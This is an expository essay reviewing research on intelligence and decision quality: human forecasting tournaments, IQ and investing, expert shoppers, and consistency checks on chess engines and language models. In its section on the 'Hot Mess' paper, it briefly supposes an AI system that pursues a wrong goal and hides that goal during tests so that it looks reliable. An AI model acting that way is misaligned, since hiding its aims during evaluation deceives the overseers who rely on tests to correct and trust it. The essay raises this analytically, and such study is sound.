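In nearly all of these studies, researchers measured people's ability without changing it, so a correlation between test scores and good choices can have several causes. Schooling may raise both, since it teaches people to take tests and to work with probabilities. In the experiments by Andersson and colleagues, more educated subjects made more safe choices on one list and fewer on the other, much as subjects with higher ability did. Subjects who take an experiment seriously will also tend to score higher on its intelligence test and make fewer careless choices, even if they are no more intelligent than the rest.

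Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, and adjusting can also remove part of the effect they want to estimate. For example, if intelligence helps people stay in education, and education teaches them to choose well, adjusting for education hides part of the benefit of intelligence.

Researchers can't assign people to be more or less intelligent, but they can occupy part of people's attention while they choose. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues cite an experiment by Deck and others in which this made people worse at arithmetic and apparently more averse to risk, although the second effect may again be random error. Such experiments show that attention affects choices, but not that people with low test scores choose badly for the same reason, since a distracted mathematician still knows the rules of probability. Researchers can also teach those rules. High-school students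 who took a course in decision-making improved their scores on tests of that skill. If the improvement lasts and carries over to decisions outside school, people can learn to choose better without becoming more intelligent.

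## Forecasts and records of real-life decisions

Some judgements made outside the classroom and the laboratory can be checked once the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives North Korea a 20% chance of testing a nuclear device by April, anyone can compare that forecast with whether a test has taken place by then. Researchers assess other judgements and choices from records of what people bought, earned or expected, using investment returns, official statistics or experts' own choices as the standard.

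### A score that rewards honesty

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.8. A forecaster who states 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she states 0.6, it rises to 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. For any true chance p and stated chance q, the expected penalty is

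p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second part is zero only if q equals p, so she does best to state what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. If she believed the probability was 0.8, her average penalty would be 0.32 for stating 0.8 but only 0.20 for stating 1, so she would gain by exaggerating.

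The first part, p(1 − p), is an unavoidable penalty that is smaller for events that are nearly certain. People can get good scores by choosing easy questions, so a comparison is fair only if everyone answers the same ones. Prizes can also undermine the incentive to state one's true probability. If everyone else in a one-question contest states 0.8, someone who states 0.9 will win whenever it rains, even though her expected penalty is higher.

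### Who forecasts well

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They estimated, for example, the chance that apartheid would end without violence. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, and sometimes even random guessing. The experts did no better in their own fields than outside them, but they did better than students who had read only short briefings. Experts who drew on many ideas were less overconfident than those who explained everything with one big theory.

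In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a forecasting tournament between university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and tested their abilities before they made any forecasts. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied the 743 people who took part for two years and made at least 30 forecasts. The agency set 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a certain date.

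Mellers and colleagues added up the penalties for every possible answer, so their scores run from 0 to 2. The volunteers averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave all the answers equal probability. The researchers also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the remaining 174. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the project, it takes about 100 questions to reliably tell skill from luck.

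These were the correlations with accuracy, with positive numbers for better forecasts:

| What the researchers measured or assigned | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence tests, combined | 0.22 |
| Tests of political knowledge, combined | 0.22 |
| Open-mindedness about evidence | 0.10 |
| Training in probability (assigned at random) | 0.17 |
| Working in a team (assigned at random) | 0.30 |
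| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

(The article also gives a correlation of 0.59 for political knowledge, but its own table shows that this is the correlation between the two knowledge tests.)

If these scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 means that the more intelligent of two volunteers was also the more accurate in about 57% of pairs. By the same calculation, the volunteer who made more forecasts per question was the more accurate in about 66% of pairs. The link with intelligence would probably be stronger among the general public, because the sample contained few people of low ability. Every volunteer had a university degree, and they did about as well as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

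People who revised their forecasts often had an advantage because they could use later news. Suppose two people say 50% on a question that stays open for 100 days, and one moves to 90% halfway through. If the event happens, the person who updated has an average daily penalty of 0.13 on the simple scale, while the other has 0.25. When Mellers and colleagues counted only first forecasts, the benefit of updating disappeared, but the other links remained strong. Much of the reward for effort therefore came from keeping informed. More intelligent people also updated more often, which accounted for part of their advantage.

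The correlation between accuracy and scores on the main intelligence test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have helped less able forecasters catch up, but the later questions may also have been different. Personal traits alone accounted for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and traits, training, teams and effort together accounted for about two fifths. Only training and teams were assigned at random, so only their effects are clearly causal. For example, people who already understand politics may enjoy the work more and spend longer on it.

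After the first year, the project put its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them *superforecasters*. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Ability, practice, motivation and skilled teammates all contributed to their accuracy.

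### AI forecasters

Language models now forecast the same kinds of events. Researchers have to test them on questions whose answers aren't yet known, because a model's training data may describe past events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing test of this kind, ForecastBench. In October 2025 the institute reported average penalties, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Models had by then overtaken the general public, and more capable models generally forecast better.

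The institute extended the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have appeared since its report, so the gap it measured is out of date and may have closed. The comparison also depends heavily on the adjustment for question difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the models faced many later ones. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. That is a strong result, but luck can strongly affect the ranking in a single contest of about 60 questions.

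These results are clearer evidence than the human correlations that ability improves forecasts, because the models vary far more in ability than the volunteers did. But newer models have usually also been trained on more text, so their advantage comes partly from knowledge. A model can also be accurate on separate questions and still make forecasts that contradict one another, as the next section discusses.

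### Questions without an answer

To estimate how many lives a mask mandate would save, a government might ask forecasters how many people will die if it introduces the mandate and how many will die if it doesn't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that the difference can be badly misleading, because governments are more likely to introduce such rules when an epidemic is severe.

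For example, suppose a mild epidemic would kill 100,000 people and a severe one 400,000, the two are equally likely, and masks would cut deaths by 10% in either. The government is 20% likely to require masks in the mild case and 80% likely in the severe one. An honest forecaster should expect 0.2 × 90,000 + 0.8 × 360,000 = 306,000 deaths with the rule and 0.8 × 100,000 + 0.2 × 400,000 = 160,000 without it. The rule appears to nearly double deaths, although it saves lives in both cases.

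Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government introduced the rule immediately and everything else stayed the same. This is the right question for the decision, but nobody can check the answer, because at least one of the two futures, with the rule or without it, never happens. Forecasts about the next century have a similar problem, because the forecasters will die before the outcomes are known and so can't be paid for accuracy.

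*Reciprocal scoring* is a way to reward effort on such questions. The organisers divide people with good records into two teams that don't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work out the most accurate answer it can, she should do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, compares the accurate answer to a meeting place that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

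People rewarded for giving matching forecasts can agree on an inaccurate one. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next hundred years. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work, and in each case nobody would gain by changing her answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, the other two can win only by doing it too. The method therefore needs some participants who care about the truth for its own sake.

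It can also discourage people from using what only they know. If a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few people understand, and doubts that the other team will find it, she is better off ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. But this understates the problem, since one person who finds the article will hardly move the team's median unless she persuades the others.

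To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions about a date two weeks away, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. They assigned each person at random to one of three groups. One group could win money for forecasts close to the facts, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the last by a lottery that had nothing to do with accuracy. The table gives the median errors, on a scale where lower is better and the control group's average is 0:

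| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the facts | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid by the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not paid for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two paid groups were about equally accurate in their central forecasts. Those paid according to the facts did slightly better on the whole range, which included how high or low people thought the number might go. Both groups did better than the control group. This is good evidence that people try just as hard when they have to match a skilled panel. But the experimenters had told the superforecasters who took part that the facts would decide their own prizes. Nobody has that incentive on an unanswerable question, so the experiment doesn't test the method in the situation it is meant for.

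### When everyone makes the same mistake

In August 2020 Karger and colleagues used the method on a real problem. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected the largest reduction in deaths from a combination of a mask rule, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year.

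The forecasters also estimated how many people would die without any sudden change of policy, and these estimates could be checked against official counts. Their median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, while the official count was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had already died by the end of September. Because most of the forecasters guessed too low, someone who had foreseen the true number would have lost money under reciprocal scoring.

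The mathematical argument for the method leaves out this danger because it assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average and that their errors are independent, so the errors tend to cancel in a large group. Forecasters who rely on the same news and models can all be wrong in the same direction, and agreement between the teams then shows only that they reasoned alike.

The ranking of policies could be right even if the totals were too low. Karger and colleagues compared it with later research, which also found that contact tracing and bans on very large gatherings had done relatively little. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The orders in those studies were often less strict than the one the forecasters had considered, so the disagreement doesn't show who was wrong.

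In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other 7 said they had sometimes departed from it, by about 15% on average. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using similar scores for distant dangers to humanity, where a death count would come too late to reveal a mistake that forecasters share.

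### From a forecast to a choice

An accurate forecast does not yet make a good decision. The fruit grower, who gets 6 for picking tonight and either 10 (no frost) or 1 (frost) for waiting, should wait only if the chance of frost is below 4/9, or about 44%. Consider two forecasts on different nights:

| True chance of frost | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | What she does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
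| 48% | 40% | 0.0064 | Waits | 0.32 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.09 | Picks | 0 |

The forecast for the second night has a Brier score 14 times worse, but it does no harm, because she would have picked with the true probability too. The forecast with the smaller error costs her money because it falls on the wrong side of 44%. A forecaster who wanted to help this grower would take most care near 44%, but the Brier score doesn't reward that. It also treats a missed danger and a false alarm alike. Mellers and colleagues note that real intelligence analysts raise the alarm more readily when missing an attack would be the worse mistake.

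A forecast may also not be enough to decide what to do. A diplomat who knows that Assad will probably stay in power still can't tell from that whether sanctions would weaken him. She needs to know what would follow from each of her options, and how much she cares about each result.

### Intelligence and investing

Finland has unusually good records of financial choices. Nearly all Finnish men take an intelligence test at about 19 or 20, when they begin military service. The test has 120 questions on mathematics, language and logic, and the army gives each man a score from 1 to 9. In *IQ and Stock Market Participation*, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2009) matched the scores of about 158,000 men with their tax returns and with official registers of share ownership at the end of 2000.

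Handley (2012), in *IQ and Stock Market Participation (Digest Summary)*, reports that in the final version of the study, 10% of the men with the lowest IQ score owned shares, compared with 47% of those with the highest. After the researchers adjusted for income, wealth, occupation and dozens of other factors, a gap of 20 percentage points remained. It was about the same size among the richest tenth of men, who could easily afford a broker's fees.

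Standard economic theory implies that almost everyone should own some shares, because shares pay more on average than safe savings. By that standard, the men who owned none made a mistake. But Handley also reports that men with low scores who did invest earned at least 0.21 to 0.33 percentage points a year less for the risk they took, because they spread their money over fewer companies. The researchers conclude that staying out may have been sensible for such men. A difference of that size seems too small to justify owning no shares, though it makes shares less attractive to them.

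In *IQ and Stock Market Trading* (2011), the same researchers examined daily trades made between 1995 and 2002 by the men who did invest. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, perhaps because selling at a loss means admitting a mistake. Men with high IQ scores did this less. They were also more willing to sell losing shares in December, which reduces the year's tax bill, and less inclined to buy what other private investors had just been buying.

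*IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012) reports that the high scorers' shares earned 2.2 percentage points a year more than those of men with below-average scores. Over 20 years, €10,000 grows to about €26,500 at 5% a year and about €40,200 at 7.2%. The gap in annual returns was 4.9 points once the researchers included the effect of when people entered and left the market.

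The two groups' holdings were similarly risky by the usual measures, so the high scorers do not seem to have earned more simply by taking more risk. But the returns come from eight years in one small stock market, during a boom and a crash in technology shares. Investors who buy the same kinds of shares gain and lose together, so the returns of thousands of men provide much less evidence than thousands of independent bets would. The habit of selling losing shares for tax reasons is better evidence of good choices than the returns are, since its benefit doesn't depend on which shares later did well.

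The men took the test about ten years before the typical trade, so success with shares can't have raised their scores. But their families might have influenced both their scores and their success. To check this, the researchers used old addresses to identify brothers who had grown up together, and found that differences between brothers' scores helped predict which of them owned shares. Comparing brothers removes the effect of whatever they shared, such as their parents' wealth, but not the effect of differences in their friends, schooling or personality.

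### How long people expect to live

Decisions about pensions and savings depend on how long a person expects to live. Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, studied whether more intelligent people estimate this more accurately. According to ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions*, 3,946 people over 50 in England estimated their chances of reaching a certain age, and Dawson compared their answers with official mortality statistics. The errors of people with low IQs were more than twice as large as those of people with high IQs. *Born to be Biased*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the answers of people with low IQs also contained more random noise.

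Official statistics give the average chance of survival for people of the same age and sex, but each person's own chance can differ. A heavy smoker with a weak heart who says 30% may be right even if the table gives 60%. This matters here because intelligence is linked to survival. Ritchie (2015) cites a review in which people who scored one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher in youth had a 24% lower risk of dying in the following decades.

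Suppose the table gives everyone a 60% chance. If the risk of death differs by that much per 15 points, the true chance is about 68% for someone 15 points above average and 51% for someone 15 points below. If both state their true chances, their answers differ from the table by nearly the same amount, 8 and 9 percentage points. But if both are too pessimistic by 10 percentage points, they say 58% and 41%. The first answer then differs from the table by 2 percentage points and the second by 19, although both people made the same mistake. Unless researchers allow for people's own health, a comparison with average figures could therefore create or exaggerate a link with intelligence. It could also hide one if people were too optimistic.

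Dawson repeated the analysis with genetic variants linked to IQ. Chance determines which of a parent's variants a child inherits, so the variants work somewhat like a lottery that gives some people slightly higher IQ scores. This makes it less likely that schooling or income explains the whole result. But variants that raise IQ may also be associated with longer life, so the problem with the mortality table remains. Inheritance is also strictly random only among children of the same parents, because families differ in both genes and circumstances.

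The study measured expectations, not decisions, so its data don't fully support ScienceBlog's headline. Someone who badly misjudges her lifespan may still save a sensible amount because her employer pays into a pension for her.

### What experts choose for themselves

Another approach is to see what the best-informed people choose for themselves. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues took this approach with American shopping records. When the study appeared, one pharmacy chain sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own brand, with the same drug and dose, for $1.99. The average shopper bought the famous brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, and pharmacists 9%. Professional cooks also bought famous brands of basics such as salt and sugar less often than other people with similar backgrounds did.

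The experts' choices make a convincing standard here because everyone who buys aspirin wants much the same thing, and pharmacists know whether the expensive tablets work better and have no reason to deceive themselves. Income can't easily explain the difference, since pharmacists earn more than most people and can better afford the brand. The result suggests that many shoppers would save money if they knew what pharmacists know. But some may get more relief from a name they trust, which might be worth the extra $4 to them.

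The result is very different for medical guidelines. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (2022), Amy Finkelstein and colleagues used Swedish records to measure how often patients followed 63 guidelines on medicines. Patients without a doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. Doctors and their close relatives followed them 3.8 percentage points less often than otherwise similar patients.

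Doctors and their families chose slightly worse than other people if the guidelines are the standard. Their choices could instead be the better standard, which would mean that the guidelines are wrong for many patients and that doctors know when to depart from them. Doctors may also take risks with their own health that they would not take with a patient's, or get medicines too easily. The records don't show which explanation is right, but they make it unlikely that people ignore medical advice mainly out of ignorance. If they did, doctors and their families would follow the advice more than others do.

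### Income, schooling and aims

The groups in these records differ in more than knowledge or intelligence. The Finnish men with the highest test scores earned about twice as much as those with the lowest and were far less likely to be unemployed. By one calculation, differences in wealth, education and income account for 64% of the 37-point gap in share ownership, which leaves about 13 points for other causes. Intelligence may still explain part of that 64%, if it helped the men earn the money they invested. Another part may come from rich parents who gave their sons both better schooling and their first shares.

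The data on schooling were also crude. In their 2009 version, Grinblatt and colleagues did not know how long each man had studied, so they used the average for people of his age in his postal district. By this measure, the share with a university degree rises only from 15% among the lowest scorers to 20% among the highest, and the true difference is surely larger. Adjusting for these averages therefore leaves some of the effect of schooling in the estimate for intelligence.

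People's aims are even harder to adjust for, because tax records don't include them. A man who spends his evenings studying the market and earns 2.2 percentage points more on €5,000 gains €110 a year. If he enjoys studying the market, the money is a bonus, but someone who would rather play with his children isn't making a mistake by earning less. Investment returns measure how well people choose only to the extent that they want money, just as the guidelines measure it only for patients who want the outcomes the guidelines are meant to achieve.

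Lotteries for places at medical school can separate expert knowledge from family background, because chance decides which applicants in a draw become doctors. Yiqun Chen, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova used such lotteries in Sweden and concluded in 2022 that having a doctor in the family leads relatives to look after their health better and live longer. In the Netherlands, Elisabeth Artmann and colleagues followed the parents of almost 22,000 applicants and found that having a child who was a doctor made little difference to the parents' medical care or risk of dying. Even a fair lottery can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the winners' relatives also gain a family member with a high income and colleagues in the hospital.

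## AI systems: capability, consistency and judges who know less

A programmer can change an AI system's ability directly, which nobody can do with a person's intelligence. She can let a chess program search eight times as many positions before each move, or train a larger version of a language model on the same text, and then give both versions the same task. Some AI systems also surpass every human judge. Chess engines, for example, play so well that no grandmaster can reliably tell, just by looking, whether one of their moves is a mistake.

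### Finding errors without the right answers

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team has to get through the group stage to win, so at least one of these forecasts is wrong, and anyone can see this before the tournament starts. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their unknown right answers. The method needs a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between the right answers:

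P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

When a set of questions satisfies condition P, the correct answers must satisfy condition Q. If the system's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong.

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, and consistent answers may all be wrong. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would never contradict itself, though many of its ratings would be wrong. Contradictions also don't show which forecaster is more accurate. Someone who gives rain a 12% chance and no rain a 90% chance contradicts herself, but if the day is dry, her forecast is much closer to the truth than a consistent forecast of 90% for rain and 10% for no rain.

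### Contradictions within chess engines

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. (Pawns matter because they move in only one direction.)
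- Exchanging the two sides' positions, along with whose turn it is, should not change the rating for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change who is winning.
- Making the engine's own recommended move should hardly change the rating, since the engine already assumes the best play.

For example, these two positions are equivalent because the second is the first rotated 180 degrees. Capital letters mark White's king and rook, and small letters mark Black's.

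```
8  .  .  .  .  k  .  .  .      8  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
7  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .      7  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  r      6  .  .  R  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .      5  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .      4  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  R  .  .      3  r  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .      2  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
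1  .  K  .  .  .  .  .  .      1  .  .  .  k  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h         a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Positions without pawns are rare in strong players' games, so the researchers generated 200,000 of them at random for the first check. For the other three they used 400,000 positions from master-level games. The table shows how often two ratings that should have agreed differed by more than a given amount:

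| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but the ratings still differed by more than a quarter of the scale in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

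Eight times as much search reduced failures on the recommended-move check by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. Differences above 0.05 fell from 19.5% of positions to 6.5%, and those above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. The decline was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If it continued, reducing failures to a hundredth would take about 160 times as much search for differences above 0.25 and about 6,000 times as much for those above 0.05.

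The number of contradictions found also depends on how hard researchers look for them. Fluri and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest contradictions so far. It found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.

Equally strong players can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of Stockfish until each played about as well as Leela. The older version, which used a formula written by experts, needed far more search to reach that level. Its ratings changed by more than 0.25 after a recommended move in 1.6% of positions, compared with 5.1% for the newer version, which used a neural network. With no more search than the newer version, the older one lost this advantage. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), later researchers found Stockfish much more consistent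 when it searched deeper, and reported that for each position the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain depth.

A contradiction doesn't always lead to a bad move. If an engine rates every option in a position 0.3 too high, it will contradict its rating of the rotated board but still choose the right move.

### Contradictions between forecasts

Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on questions about the future. The table shows how often their answers failed each check by more than a fixed threshold:

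| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite should add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question should not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities, such as the world record for 100 metres, can change in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) should equal P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

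Fluri and colleagues conclude from the last row that complicated checks may keep exposing errors even as models improve. But part of the high failure rate comes from how they scored that check. They took the square root of the difference between the two sides of Bayes' rule, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to count as a failure, whereas on the first two checks the difference had to exceed 0.2. The small improvement from one model to the next is better evidence for their conclusion, because they scored both models the same way.

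In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then varied the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. A critic can see that something is wrong with these decisions without knowing which suspects deserved bail.

These models are now old. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested newer ones with ten checks, and measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win, and will buy bets at those prices. A bettor can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The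 paper's measure uses a more elaborate betting rule, and counts a failure when the guaranteed profit is at least as large as it would be if the model gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

By this stricter standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the checks on opposites and on rewording. This threshold differs too much from the earlier one to compare o1-mini's consistency with GPT-4's.

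More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the betting measure and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The check most strongly correlated with the Brier score was whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. A check on "A or B" had correlations of only 0.14 and −0.24. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and the highest of their 40 correlations are probably partly due to luck. Better models may also simply be better at both consistency and accuracy.

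Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model more consistent would also make its forecasts more accurate. They asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

The arithmetic suggests why. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the adjustment changes the forecasts to about 45% and 55%. The two Brier penalties add up to 0.605 instead of 0.61 if the event happens, and 0.405 instead of 0.41 if it doesn't. The gain is certain but tiny, and it applies only to the two answers together. On the original question alone, the forecast gets worse if the event happens.

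Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 consistency checks on questions that nobody can settle before 2028. Researchers can use them to compare models immediately, but the checks, like reciprocal scoring, can miss errors that are consistent with one another.

### Language models and rotated boards

Hu and colleagues gave similar chess checks to six general-purpose language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received each position as a line of text and estimated White's advantage in pawns. Estimates for two equivalent positions counted as consistent if they differed by no more than three pawns, roughly the value of a knight.

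On rotated boards, the best of the six models gave consistent estimates for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the worst for 1.6%. The models often refused to evaluate a rotated position because they had misread it. In 818 answers they claimed that one side had more than one king, although each side always had exactly one. Rotation puts White's pieces where Black's usually stand, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the models rely on familiar patterns of text instead of working out the position.

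The positions may explain part of the failure. The researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. In 223 of the 500 pairs, castling was possible before the rotation but not after it. But the models refused to evaluate original positions 355 times and rotated ones 1,367 times, so rotation clearly made things worse.

On four other tests, such as reflecting the board or describing it in words, the models' ranking by consistency matched their ranking by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two were swapped. This is more evidence that more consistent models tend to be more accurate, though again from a small number of models.

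The study also shows that an average can mislead. GPT-5.1 had the largest average difference on rotated boards, which made it look the least consistent of the six models. But the average included only pairs in which a model gave ordinary estimates for both positions. GPT-5.1 did so in 366 pairs, while the others refused or claimed a forced checkmate in most of theirs. The average therefore favoured models that gave fewer usable answers.

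### Random and systematic errors

A contradiction doesn't show whether a system would make the same mistake again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable AI systems fail in a consistent direction, as they would if they pursued a wrong goal, or at random. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

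Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*. Suppose three models each answer ten yes-or-no questions many times:

| Model | Right answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on nine questions, always wrong on the tenth | 90% | 0% |
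| Right nine times in ten on every question | 90% | 90% |
| Right 99 times in 100 on every question | 99% | 99% |

The figures use squared error, one of several versions of the measure that gave Hägele and colleagues similar results. The third model is the best of the three and also the most "incoherent", because the measure describes the type of error, not the amount, and almost none of the model's few errors are systematic.

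Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their most robust result was that variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, which could explain this result, so they split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

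*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. A long argument may make more of the possible answers to a question look plausible than a short one, which may support only one or two. The scatter would then come from the question and reveal little about the model. The experiment can't rule this out, because the models chose how long to reason. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model but one.

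The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of their remaining error was smaller on easy questions and larger on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (random error), meaning that they learnt the correct target sooner than they learnt to reach it reliably.

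The paper drew strong criticism, above all for suggesting that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper emphasised the few experiments in which larger models were more incoherent. It also objects that a powerful system could score as highly incoherent and still be dangerous, and that a broken program that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. Another post, *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, argues that the paper's measure of incoherence combines failures with different causes and remedies.

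In reply to RobertM, the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and that they had overstated some of the implications. In their revised summary, they describe the link between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still defend the main inference because a capable system with a wrong goal should miss the intended result in the same way each time. That is reasonable for a system that pursues its goal openly, but one that hid its goal during tests would give good answers there, and its few errors might well be random.

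Total error matters more than its split between bias and variance for judging whether intelligence improves choices, and total error fell as models grew. The split matters for correcting the errors that remain. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each made up half of the error, averaging 32 answers would remove about 48% of the error. Averaging doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

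### Preferences that fit together

The results of *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, seem to point the other way. The researchers asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, and checked whether a single scale of value could explain the answers. The answers of larger and more capable models fitted such a scale better. They also contained fewer circular rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would give a 25% chance of a circle among any three outcomes, while in the largest models the chance was below 1%.

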